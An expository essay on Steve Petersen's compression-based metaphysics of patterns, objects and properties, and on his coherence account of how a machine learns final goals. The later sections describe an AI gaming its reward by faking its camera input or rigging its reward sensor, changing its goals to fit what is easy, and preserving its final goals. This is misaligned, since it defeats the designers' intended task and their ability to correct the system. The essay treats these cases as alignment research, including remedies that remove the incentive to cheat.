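# Steve Petersen's use of algorithmic information theory and its bearing on how machines reason about goals

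## Compression as a measure of pattern and simplicity

Algorithmic information theory is the mathematical study of how far a computer can compress individual pieces of data. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at its central idea, that the amount of information in an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. This program can be much shorter than the data when the data are very regular, but not when they have no regularity. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, uses this mathematics to say what patterns, objects, properties and explanations are. In separate papers, he argues that an intelligent machine would have to work out its complex final goals, the things it seeks for their own sake, by seeking coherence. Those papers mention compression only briefly, so how much support one body of work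 gives the other is an open question.

Petersen wrote about coherence before he turned to compression. His 2003 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan was titled *Belief-Desire Coherence*, and he joined Niagara University in 2006. His curriculum vitae (Petersen 2026) first shows work on compression in 2007, when he gave a talk on minimum message length, a statistical measure of simplicity, as "truth-conducive" (tending to lead to true theories). In 2011 he spoke remotely at a memorial conference for Solomonoff at Monash University in Australia, and the talk became *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics* in the 2013 volume. From 2017 he pursued both interests. "Superintelligence as superethical" (2017) and "Machines learning values" (2020) concern the goals of machines. *Composition as pattern* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), "Multiple patterns, multiple explanations" (2023) and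 "Abstractions by patterns" (2026) concern patterns. Since 2021 he has also held grants for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### The shortest program

The theory starts with a fixed reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and halt.

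Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, compare a run of n zeros with a record of n tosses of a fair coin. A program for the zeros needs an instruction to print 0 repeatedly and the number n. Writing n so that the machine can tell where the number ends takes roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. For a million zeros this comes to about thirty bits, plus a fixed overhead for the instruction. The shortest program for a million coin tosses will almost certainly contain the whole sequence and a command to print it, which takes about a million bits. The binary digits of π look as disordered as coin tosses, but they have a hidden regularity that lets a short program calculate as many of them as one likes.

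The "almost certainly" comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program that compresses one of them by at least 10 bits has at most n − 10 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰, or 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1, binary strings that short. Each program outputs at most one string, so fewer than 1 string in 512 can be compressed by 10 bits or more, and fewer than 1 in 500,000 by 20 or more. Grünwald and Vitányi get a tighter limit of 1 in 1,024 for 10 bits because they allow only sets of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. The scarcity of compressible strings matters to Petersen because a test of pattern would be useless if most data passed it.

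No program can calculate K(x) for every x. If one could, a slightly longer program could run through all strings in order, stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits, and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would not have the complexity it was chosen for. A computer can search for shorter and shorter programs that print x, and the best length found so far falls towards K(x), but in general nobody can tell how close it has come. Petersen accepts that a creature can likewise be mistaken about which data even its own hardware can compress, because good compressions are hard to find.

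### Prediction and the choice of hypothesis

Kolmogorov and Chaitin wanted to define randomness, whereas Solomonoff wanted to predict what comes next. In his method, Solomonoff induction, every program that reproduces the observations so far gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose only two programs fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and they disagree about the next symbol. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the shorter program's prediction gets a probability of 8/9. Once the symbol arrives, any program that predicted it wrongly is ruled out.

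Solomonoff kept all the programs that fit the data rather than only the shortest. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, shows why this can matter. A single program of 100 bits has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but 2⁵⁰ different programs of 110 bits have a combined weight of 2⁻⁶⁰, which is far larger. Petersen speaks of inferring to the least complex explanation, in the singular, so his version of Ockham's razor (the rule of preferring simpler explanations) is closer to Kolmogorov's measure than to Solomonoff's mixture. The difference may shrink as data accumulate, since Solomonoff expected almost all the weight to go to the single best method of prediction for very long strings.

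Solomonoff induction is as uncomputable as K(x). Minimum description length is its practical relative, and it gets round the problem by using description languages more limited than a full programming language. Given data D, one chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data when one encodes them with the hypothesis's help. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s. To copy it out takes 10,000 bits. The hypothesis that each symbol is 0 with probability 4/5 costs around 14 bits to state, if one states it by giving the number of 1s, and the data then need only about 7,200. One could also write the entire sequence into the hypothesis. L(D|H) would fall to nothing, but L(H) would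 rise to 10,000 and the saving would disappear. In this way the formula guards against overfitting, the mistake of treating accidents in the data as laws.

The weak point is L(H). As Grünwald says, the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the choice of code needs justification. This is still a problem. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the two-part code as generally suboptimal and notes that for neural networks one must first round the parameters to some precision, which affects the trade-off between the two terms.

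Minimum message length, the subject of Petersen's 2007 talk, is a closely related measure that comes from the statistician Chris Wallace. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006) defend it in *Bayes Not Bust!* as the right definition of a theory's simplicity, against philosophers who prefer a different statistical criterion. Petersen later suggested that this line of work could explain what it means for a theory to be approximately true.

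### Dennett's real patterns

To get from compression to claims about what exists, Petersen starts from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked whether beliefs are real, given that nobody has found them in the brain the way one finds cells. He proposed a "mild" realism, according to which beliefs are real in the way that patterns are, because attributing them to people lets us predict what people will do.

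Dennett used six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots, to explain when a pattern is real. One program printed all six as five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. The simplest way to send a picture is dot by dot, as a "bit map", which takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, it is shorter to describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. The list grows with the noise, and for the noisiest picture the description is no shorter than the bit map. Dennett, who cites Chaitin's definition of randomness, concluded that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". There can therefore be real patterns that no human will ever notice.

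Petersen reports that he had been working on the Kolmogorov approach independently and was surprised to find the same notion when he returned to Dennett's paper. He goes further than Dennett by using patterns to define objects and properties. Dennett declined to base a general theory of what exists on them.

One objection applies to both of them. In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, a chapter in a volume Petersen co-edited, McAllister (2026) points out that how well a pattern compresses a dataset depends on the noise accompanying it. If the other causes acting on the data change in a suitable way, some spurious pattern will compress the new data better than a pattern whose genuine cause is still at work. McAllister concludes that economy of description cannot distinguish real patterns from bogus ones.

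This objection only partly succeeds against Dennett. He requires only a compression shorter than the bit map, not the best one, so he can count several patterns in the same data as real. If noise overwhelms a pattern completely, he accepts that the pattern is not there, whatever process produced the data. That answer is unsatisfying for McAllister's purpose, because he wants patterns to be evidence of causes. Petersen is more vulnerable to the objection, because his account of objects does appeal to the best compression.

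### The choice of reference machine

"Shortest program" is undefined until someone chooses a machine to run it. The usual answer to this more basic difficulty is the invariance theorem, which Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate with LISP and Java. Someone can write a translator in LISP that turns any Java program into an equivalent LISP one. Putting the translator in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. So the complexity of x in LISP exceeds its complexity in Java by at most a constant, which is roughly the length of the translator and is the same for every x. A translator in the other direction gives the converse. A difference of a few thousand bits would still leave a million zeros far simpler than the results of a million coin tosses.

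But the constant depends on the pair of machines, and the theorem allows anyone to choose the machine after seeing the data. Petersen gives a short proof of how bad this can be. For any finite string x longer than one bit, and any universal machine, we can build a new machine that outputs x whenever its input begins with 1. When the input begins with 0, the new machine removes the 0 and passes the rest to the old machine. The new machine is still universal, since it can run every program the old one could with one extra bit added. It also compresses x to a single bit, however random x looked.

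The invariance theorem still holds here, but it doesn't help. The old machine needs a program containing x to simulate the new one, so the theorem's constant is about as large as the complexity in dispute. Grünwald says that, in practice, the theorem is not very informative for small samples.

Dennett had considered a simpler version of the trick, which is to name the pictures A to F and send a single letter. He replied that a general system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, so the names would have to be 900 bits long. His reply works if all the names are the same length, but it does not rule out Petersen's machine, which gives one favoured string a very short name and lengthens all the others by one bit. Petersen remarks that Dennett either missed the problem or chose not to address it.

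One of Petersen's answers is that small machines are more natural than machines with a long string built in, just as green is a more natural property than "grue", which the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined as being green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. He cites the standard textbook, in which Ming Li and Paul Vitányi recommend any small universal machine whose number of states times number of symbols is below 30. A machine with fewer than 30 entries in its table of rules has no room for a long random string, so this limit excludes the rigged machine whenever the data are long. However, many machines fall within the limit, and they can give different complexities for the same data. The measure of smallness is also a choice. In the 2013 paper Petersen asks for the simplest machine "on whatever chosen measure of simplicity", and a critic can fairly ask why that measure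 should be exempt from the problem it is meant to solve.

Petersen also suggests that a modest realism is compatible with this relativity. Several contemporary metaphysicians hold what David Chalmers calls "lightweight" realism, on which questions about what exists have answers, but only relative to some framework for asking them. Petersen thinks his theory would suit many of these views, and he admits to being a pragmatist who sees little difference between the groupings we should keep track of and the groupings that exist. This position is consistent but offers little to traditional realists, to whom he recommends the theory as an account of why we find some groupings natural.

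Petersen's third answer compares this relativity to that of velocity. A car has a velocity only relative to a reference frame, yet nobody thinks velocity is unreal, because we can always state the frame and can usually leave it implicit. Petersen argues that we can normally take human hardware for granted in the same way, because members of one species have similar brains and ordinary objects are so compressible that small differences between brains will not matter. What counts as an object would then depend on a creature's architecture, not its opinions, just as what counts as visible does.

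The comparison with velocity helps with tables and cats, but it is loose. Physics has exact rules for converting a velocity from one frame to another. For two machines, there is only a limit on how much the lengths of their shortest programs for the same data can differ, and within that limit a pattern may exist for one machine and not the other. Petersen says that one machine can check what exists for another by emulating it. Emulation can confirm that a short program for some data exists by running it, but in general it cannot confirm that there is none, because that would require computing K(x). The comparison also fits awkwardly with the appeal to small machines, since no frame is the natural one for measuring velocity.

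Petersen then supposes that the machine "has been fixed for one good reason or another" and moves on to his theory of objects. This is reasonable for highly structured data. But when data are only barely compressible, whether they count as patterned still depends on the choice of machine, and Petersen does not make that choice or specify a machine that would represent human hardware. He expects evolution to have given any successful creature a fairly natural architecture, which is a plausible empirical guess but does not follow from the theory.

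Petersen also has not shown that compression leads to truth, the idea proposed in the title of the 2007 talk. In *Composition as pattern* he reasons that if objects are the compressible groupings, then Ockham's razor, which directs us to compressible groupings, seems to be a guide to truth. Someone who doubts that compressibility makes something an object has been given no separate reason to trust the razor. Solomonoff himself thought that no method of induction could be proved correct. He thought one could at most show that a method contradicts itself or gives results grossly at odds with intuition.

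## Objects and properties defined by compression

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked when several things compose a further thing, as bricks compose a house. Universalists say they always do, and so must accept an object made of a desk and the Eiffel Tower, while nihilists say they never do, and so must deny that desks exist. Most people believe in the desk and the tower but not in their sum, and it is hard to find a principle that gives this result. Petersen's principle, which he calls patternism, is that things compose a whole when together they form a real pattern. He worked it out for a very simple imaginary world in 2013 and revised it for ordinary objects in 2019.

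### A ring of cells

In the 2013 paper, Petersen imagines a world made of a ring of perhaps a million cells. At any moment each cell either has or lacks the world's one basic property, so a stretch of the ring is a string of 1s and 0s. He uses a ring because on a line the cells near the start would be easier to specify. A fixed universal machine moves along the cells, turning them on or off, and serves as the reference machine for K(x). Petersen uses only this measure in the paper and leaves inductive reasoning, change and causation for later work.

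A stretch of cells with contents x is a composite object if it meets three conditions:

1. It is compressible: K(x) is less than the length of a program that prints x literally, which is x's own length plus a small constant.
2. It is minimal: there is no way to cut it into shorter stretches x₁, …, xₙ such that K(x₁) + … + K(xₙ) ≤ K(x).
3. It is maximal: no longer stretch x′ contains it such that K(x′) ≤ K(x).

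Requiring compressibility already rules out universalism, since most strings are incompressible. To show what the other conditions do, Petersen takes a run of 10,000 filled cells next to a binary record of the first 10,000 decimal digits of π. The run is compressible because a program that repeats "fill a cell and move on" 10,000 times is much shorter than 10,000 separate instructions. The digits are compressible too, and so is the stretch containing both, although it seems as arbitrary a combination as the desk plus the Eiffel Tower. Petersen excludes this union by minimality. He holds that K(run) + K(digits) ≤ K(both), because describing the two together is no simpler than describing them separately.

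The run passes the minimality test even though it can be cut into two compressible halves. Each half needs its own loop, so two programs are longer together than one program for the whole run. The halves fail the maximality test because the whole run contains them and, according to Petersen, is no more complex than either.

Objects can still have other objects as parts. Suppose a stripe of 5,000 filled cells followed by a stripe of 3,000 empty ones repeats six times. A program for the whole pattern puts the loops for the two stripes inside an outer loop. This program is longer than the program for any single stripe but shorter than all twelve stripe programs combined, so each stripe is an object and so is the whole pattern.

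The definition gives existence a sharp boundary. If every odd-numbered cell in a long stretch is filled and the rest are random, the stretch is an object, much as a cloud is. But as noise increases, one more random bit eventually makes the stretch incompressible, and the object no longer exists. Petersen finds this odd but prefers it to saying that existence can be vague.

### Two difficulties with the counting

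The exclusion of the union is less secure than it looks, because the two programs overlap, which Petersen does not check for. Both contain the number 10,000, which takes about 21 bits to write so that the machine can tell where it ends. K(run) + K(digits) counts those bits twice, but a single program for both could store the number once and use it in each loop. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures such savings in general by the mutual information, K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), which is roughly the number of bits saved by describing two strings together.

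If the instructions for sharing the number take fewer bits than the sharing saves, K(both) falls below the sum and the union passes the test that was supposed to exclude it. Whether this happens with 10,000 depends on the details of the machine. But on a large enough ring, one could use a much longer arbitrary number in both places. The saving would grow with the number's length while the sharing instructions stayed the same length, so eventually the union would pass. Two unrelated patterns could then count as one object merely because the same number appears in both.

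Petersen admits another difficulty in a footnote. In binary, 10,000 takes 14 digits and 1,000 takes 10, so a run of 1,000 cells has a slightly shorter program than the run of 10,000 that contains it. Strictly, then, maximality does not exclude the shorter run, and the long run still contains many smaller objects. He doubts that the problem is deep and suggests two repairs, which he calls "kludgy". The machine could have registers that always use the maximum number of bits, so that every length takes the same number of bits. Or the maximality condition could ignore differences in complexity up to the logarithm of the difference in length.

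Under the logarithmic repair, Petersen's own stripes would barely qualify as objects. The pattern of stripes is 48,000 cells long and one filled stripe is 5,000, so the condition would ignore differences of up to log₂ 43,000, or about 15.4 bits. Unlike the program for the stripe, the program for the pattern has to contain the numbers 3,000 and 6, which take 15 bits. The stripe would therefore remain an object only because the pattern's extra loops require a few more bits.

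### Properties and sufficient statistics

One stretch of cells can have more than one pattern. Petersen imagines a string made of the pieces 111, 0010 and 011010 in an order that follows some rule. Using the pieces alone compresses the string, and using the rule as well compresses it further. He compares the pieces to the clay of a statue and the rule to the statue's shape. One could say that two objects occupy the same place, or that one object has two properties, though the second answer requires an account of what a property is.

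Petersen takes a property to be a set of possible objects, some of which may never occur. He then reuses the definition of an object. If O is the set of all possible objects in the ring world, a set P of them is a property when:

1. K(P) is less than the sum of K(o) for every object o in P.
2. There is no way to divide P into sets P₁, …, Pₙ such that K(P₁) + … + K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P).
3. No larger set P′ within O contains P such that K(P′) ≤ K(P).

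Minimality rules out properties with arbitrary alternatives, such as being either a solid block of cells or a string of digits of π, and maximality rules out properties with arbitrary restrictions, such as being a solid block that ends before cell 55,510.

The definition also makes some properties depend on how briefly a number can be described. Petersen wants "block of exactly 1,017 cells" to count as a property and "block of any compressible length" to count as a more abstract one. This works only if the narrower set is simpler than the wider one. But an arbitrary six-figure length can take 20 bits to state, and a description of the set of all compressible blocks doesn't need to include it. The wider set could then be simpler, in which case having exactly that length would not be a property.

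Petersen connects his definition to a standard idea in algorithmic information theory. A set S that contains x is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if

K(x) = K(S) + log₂|S| + c

where |S| is the number of members of S and c is the fixed cost of a program that takes a set and a position and returns the member at that position. K(x) can never be greater than the right-hand side, because giving a set and a position in it is one way to describe x. For a sufficient statistic, no other way is shorter. An example is Grünwald's 10,000-bit string with about four times as many 0s as 1s, provided that it has no other regularity. The set of all strings of that length with the same number of 1s is simple to describe, and the remaining 7,200 bits or so give a position in it. The set captures the structure of the string and the position captures the noise. In the terms of *Algorithmic Statistics*,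 the string is a typical member of the set.

*Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that the set whose only member is x is also a sufficient statistic for x. It is not minimal, because a simpler set can also be sufficient.

Petersen's theorem is that S is a property if it is a sufficient statistic for one of its members, o, and no larger set within O is simpler than S. He proves this by checking the three conditions for being a property. S meets the compressibility condition because the sufficient-statistic equation makes K(S) smaller than K(o), and therefore smaller than the total complexity of all the members.

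For minimality, suppose that one could divide S into parts whose complexities add up to no more than K(S). Call the part that contains o T. Since the other parts also have some complexity, K(T) is less than K(S). Describing T and then o's position in T is one way to describe o, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest way:

K(S) + log₂|S| + c ≤ K(T) + log₂|T| + c

Because K(T) is less than K(S), T must have more members than S. But T is only a part of S, so no such division exists.

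To show maximality, Petersen appeals to the theorem's assumption, but that assumption is weaker than the definition requires. The definition requires that no larger set P′ has K(P′) ≤ K(P), whereas the theorem assumes only that no larger set S′ has K(S′) < K(S). If a larger set has exactly the same complexity as S, the theorem's assumption can still hold, but S is not a property. Such ties are possible because program lengths are whole numbers. Changing < to ≤ in the theorem's assumption repairs the theorem.

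The argument for minimality also requires the equation to hold exactly. Grünwald and Vitányi require it to hold only up to a constant, as is usual in the field. If that constant is more than a few bits, the contradiction can disappear.

Petersen had hoped to show that every minimal sufficient statistic is a property, but he could not prove it and came to doubt it. He also could not prove anything interesting in the other direction, from properties to sufficient statistics. *Algorithmic Statistics* shows that for some strings, the simplest explicit sufficient statistic is essentially the string itself. The theorem would give such an object no property that it could share with many others.

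### The best compression of the whole scene

In *Composition as pattern*, Petersen replaces the ring with a picture made of pixels. Each pixel has or lacks each of seven basic properties, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and he draws these as shades of grey. A random pixel therefore takes 7 bits. His example has several shapes on a random background, including a triangle of a single shade and a blob whose pixels vary at random within a range of 32 shades. Since 32 is 2⁵, each pixel of the blob takes only 5 bits. A blob of 1,000 pixels would save 2,000 bits, minus the bits needed to describe its outline and its range of shades. If the blob had only ten pixels, the 20 bits saved would probably be fewer than that description requires.

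The main change is that Petersen derives maximality and minimality from a single principle, that a compressible region composes an object only if the best compression of the whole scene refers to it. The best description of a lump of clay gives the clay's texture once for the entire lump and does not refer to an arbitrary portion of it, so the portion is not an object. If the lump sits on a table, the best description covers the two separately, since a routine for "table and lump" would only call two other routines and add to the length. The shortest description of a pyramid of similar blocks describes a block once and then specifies how the blocks are arranged, so both the blocks and the pyramid are objects.

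In this version, when Petersen tests whether a pattern extends to a larger region, he compares the patterns of the two regions with their outlines already given. He does this because a spherical portion of an irregular lump of clay has a regular shape as well as the texture of clay. The change also removes the difficulty about short runs, because once the outline is given, the same instruction fills 1,000 cells or 10,000.

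The problem of the shared number is only partly solved. The best description of a scene could store 10,000 once and let two routines look it up, without any routine for the union. But Petersen's formula for minimality compares total lengths. It requires K(R) to be less than K(S) plus K of the remainder, for every region S within R. Two unrelated patterns that share a long enough number meet this requirement. A table and a lump of clay may meet it too, because both contain oxygen atoms, and the oxygen atom would need to be described only once.

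The principle about the whole scene therefore has to exclude such unions by itself. Whether it can depends on what it means for a program to refer to a region, which Petersen explains by analogy with subroutines. But the shortest program for a picture is a string of bits that need not have a separate part for each thing, and two equally short programs might divide the picture differently.

Petersen openly accepts a drawback of his view, which is that being an object is not an intrinsic matter. A portion of clay composes nothing while it is inside a larger lump, but it composes an object after someone cuts it off, even if nothing within it has changed. He takes some comfort in the matter still being "local", meaning that it cannot depend on regions that do not contain the things in question. This is not very reassuring, because the whole scene does contain them, and its best compression depends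 on everything in it. Petersen himself notes that a routine for a pair of things would save space if the pair occurred often. If a hundred distant tables each had a similar lump of clay on top, the nearby table and its lump might well compose something.

### Two quarters and a single moment

When Petersen described an early version of patternism to van Inwagen, van Inwagen pushed two quarters together on the table and asked whether he had just made a new thing. Patternism implies that he had, an answer van Inwagen found incredible. Once a program has described one coin, it needs little more than "again, here" to produce the other, so the pair is simpler to describe than the two coins separately.

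Petersen replies that purposes and histories influence our judgments. He cites evidence from David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer that a hint of purpose makes people more willing to say that things compose a whole. Coins have purposes and histories, which a chance pair of coins lacks. He also points out that van Inwagen does not believe in quarters, because on his view only living things have parts. Petersen grants that the pair counts against his theory, but thinks it a small drawback for a theory that accepts quarters and tables without accepting quarter-tables. The appeal to purposes and histories explains why we might hesitate over the pair but gives no reason to believe in it. His defence therefore rests mostly on the claim that rival theories have worse drawbacks.

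The example also shows that compression alone does not determine when things compose a whole. "Again, there" saves about as many bits when the coins lie at opposite ends of the table. Petersen avoids treating them as one object by considering only connected regions, because he thinks scattered objects need a history to unify them. This requirement does not follow from the compression principle.

Petersen's theory covers only a single moment. He sets artifacts aside because their history or function is probably essential to them, although a table is one of his opening examples. He hopes to include them later by adding time as a third dimension. Ladyman's *Patterns All The Way Up* suggests that leaving out time matters a great deal. Ladyman argues that part-whole relations in science generally unfold over time and involve interactions among the parts. Even the seemingly fixed structure of a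 solid depends on electromagnetic interactions. He warns that grid worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn cells on and off, are misleading because their cells do not genuinely interact. Petersen's pictures are static, so they lack even rules for how cells change.

The philosopher Alexander Bird has since developed a related account that includes motion. On his view, parts compose a whole when information about the whole compresses information about the parts, as it does when their positions and movements are correlated. Beni (2024), in *Constraining the Compression*, objects that such correlation is not enough to make things parts of a whole. A fleet of ships may steer by the stars of the Little Dipper, so that the stars help to describe the fleet's course, but the ships are not parts of the constellation. If Petersen added time to his account, he would therefore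 still have to say which correlations make things parts of a whole.

### A criterion based on what a pattern adds

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, ask which patterns in a dataset are real, and leave open whether the answer tells us which objects exist. They use conditional complexity, K(D|P), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs D when it has P as an extra input. P carries information about D if having P makes this program shorter. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that

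K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P) and K(P) < K(Q)

In that case, P provides all the information about D that Q could provide, and P is simpler. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it is not dispensable.

Their example starts with three random strings of 200 megabytes each, A₁, A₂ and A₃. Joined together, they form A, and the dataset D is two copies of A. The shortest program for D is about 600 megabytes long, or about 400 if it has A₁ as an input. It is also about 400 if the input is Q, which is A₁ followed by 200 megabytes of irrelevant noise. Under an earlier definition by James Ladyman and Don Ross, Q is a real pattern. Under the new criterion, Q is dispensable because A₁ shortens the program by the same amount and is simpler.

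This conflicts with Petersen's 2013 definition. Suñé and Martínez count both A and A₁ as real patterns in D, but for Petersen neither is an object, because both are random and therefore incompressible. Only the doubled string can qualify. Suñé and Martínez want to allow for partial patterns because scientists study them. Biologists, for example, learn from CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base C is unusually often followed by G, although nobody could reconstruct a genome from these alone.

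They reject sufficient statistics as an account of patterns for the same reason. A sufficient statistic separates all the structure in a string from all its noise, whereas a scientific pattern may cover only some of the structure and may include accidental details. This weakens Petersen's suspicion that properties and sufficient statistics have a deeper connection, but it does not affect his theorem, which shows only that certain sufficient statistics are properties.

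Their criterion would not answer van Inwagen's question, because it removes padding but not arbitrary sums. Suppose one joins A₁ to A₃. The two strings together provide more information about D than either does alone, and A provides still more but is more complex. The combination is therefore not dispensable, and the criterion has no equivalent of Petersen's minimality condition.

Suñé and Martínez also admit that any random string becomes a real pattern if one constructs a dataset from two copies of it. They respond that only "bona fide" datasets, from actual research, should count, but they postpone defining the term. Petersen doesn't need this restriction because his data are the contents of the scene, though his account relies on the best compression of that scene, which no general method can compute.

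## Learning a final goal by seeking coherence

Petersen's papers on the goals of machines respond to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The only final goal of a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could therefore be to make as many paperclips as possible. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he warned that such a machine might turn everything, including us, into paperclips.

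Petersen's reply, *Superintelligence as superethical* (2017), points out how vague that goal is. The machine would need to know whether staples, C-clamps, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use count as paperclips. It would also need to know whether something still counts if nobody can ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. If only usable clips count, the machine is much less dangerous. Programmers could settle some of these questions in advance, but many would remain. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't help, because the machine would still need to know whether to copy the sample's shape, its history, or the dust on its surface. Petersen concludes that even a slightly abstract goal has too many details to program. Bostrom agrees that a machine would have to learn complex human values.

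### Hume's dilemma

Machines learn instrumental goals easily. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually leads to wins. It gives up the queen when doing so would win the game, because winning is the standard by which it evaluates everything else.

There is no further standard for judging a final goal. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, the old goal must have failed to meet some standard, and that standard seems to have been the real final goal. If the machine changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and does not count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs can change our goals only by way of another goal we already have.

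In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen explains the difference in terms of what a goal contains. "Gather the purple berries" is both an instruction and a hypothesis about how to get nourishment, and experience can show that the hypothesis is false. A final goal seems to be only an instruction, with no hypothesis for experience to correct.

His answer comes from specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more precise. In his example, Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol* could be described as replacing the goal of hoarding money with the goal of spreading cheer, or as always wanting to be happy and finding out what happiness involves. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between these descriptions. When a goal is vague enough, working out what it means is a way of learning it.

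The standard for this work is coherence, which means adjusting beliefs and goals together so that they fit best overall, and any of them can be revised. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres is incoherent, so part of it must change. If the machine believes that a material does not exist, it cannot coherently aim to make paperclips from it. Goals also influence beliefs, since a machine that aims to make strong, light paperclips has a reason to study materials science.

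Petersen's model for this, which he takes from Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt, is like planning the seating at a wedding, though in his footnotes he prefers an account based on compression. The planner scores each pair of guests on how well they get on, then looks for the arrangement with the highest total. There are more than 10⁸⁵ ways to seat 100 guests at ten tables of ten, so no computer could check them all, and in general one can only hope for a good approximation.

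Petersen changed his description of coherence between the two papers. In 2017 he called it "too formal to count as a goal", which was supposed to let it escape the dilemma. In 2020 he said that maximal coherence could be called the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". On that description, the agent learns only what its fixed final goal requires. Petersen, like Bostrom, is willing to call this learning. But the new description makes his answer more modest, because it explains how a vague goal acquires details without explaining how an agent with a precise goal could learn a better one.

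### Averaging over possible goals

The machine that Petersen uses as his main example is one that Bostrom adapted from a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. It has no single utility function, which is a rule that scores each possible state of the world. Instead it considers many candidates and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. In Petersen's notation, the machine's estimate of the value of a world w is

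Û(w) = Σ Uᵢ(w) P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

where Uᵢ(w) is the score that candidate i gives to w, and P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability that candidate i is right if the world is w.

Suppose a machine is 60% confident that only usable paperclips count and 40% confident that clips of any size do. Filling a warehouse with microscopic clips scores 100 if any size counts and 0 otherwise, so its estimated value is 40. Making ordinary clips scores 50 either way, so the machine does that. The probabilities depend on w because facts about the world can affect which candidate is right. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a sandwich-delivery drone that should want to fly to your home or your workplace, depending on where you are.

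The symbol ν stands for the "value criterion", which defines what makes a utility function the right one. Bostrom's example is a machine whose task is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. Its guesses about those values can change as it learns more about him, but it always tries to realise them. Petersen objects that the criterion is therefore the machine's real final goal, and that the machine does not learn it. Designers would still have to specify the criterion, which may be about as hard as specifying the values directly. Bostrom concedes that only the machine's beliefs about its final goal change, not the goal itself.

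Petersen also says that this machine is basically a coherence reasoner, because it uses beliefs to work out its goals and goals to decide which beliefs to form. That seems generous, since coherence reasoning leaves everything open to revision and this machine can never revise its criterion. Its reasoning looks more like ordinary learning from evidence about an unknown fact.

### Thinkful wishing

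Many AI systems learn by maximising a reward signal, and a clever enough system could get the reward without doing the task. If it gets a reward for seeing piles of paperclips, it could tape a photograph of paperclips to its camera. Petersen compares this to wishful thinking, in which we change our beliefs to fit our desires. A machine that can revise its goals could also do the opposite and change its desires to fit what is easy to get, as we do when we decide that the grapes we can't reach are probably sour. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", a term from his work with Eric Lormand.

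*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter 2016) describes a chess-playing machine that receives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 and uses it to learn which results are good. The machine gives a probability of 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 on both. But the machine can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. A loss that earns 1 is impossible if losses are worth −1, so the machine would become certain that losses are good. It therefore prefers losing, because it would then judge that it had done very well.

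Their remedy is to allow only actions for which the machine's forecast of its rewards matches the rewards it should expect given its current beliefs about the goal. Rigging the sensor guarantees a reward of 1, but the machine thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves that reward, so the rule forbids rigging. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the machine prefers the neutral result. Everitt and Hutter prove that the rule removes the incentive to cheat when the machine takes one action and receives one reward, and they leave longer sequences for later work. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) reports a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knows of general agents with the features this solution needs.

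Everitt and Hutter's rule works because the machine cannot give it up. This is awkward for Petersen, since a coherence reasoner becomes more coherent when it gives up an unattainable goal, because doing so removes a conflict. He says that whether we give up on grapes we can't reach or look for a ladder depends on what other considerations are nearby. This is a fair description of people, but it doesn't explain why a machine would keep its designers' goals when they turned out to be difficult.

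### From coherence to ethics

The 2017 paper argues that coherence would lead a machine with a complex goal towards ethical behaviour. It begins with coherence over time. Bostrom holds that almost any agent has a reason to preserve its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Petersen adds an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines Hortense, a woman who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks she is so incoherent that she hardly counts as one agent.

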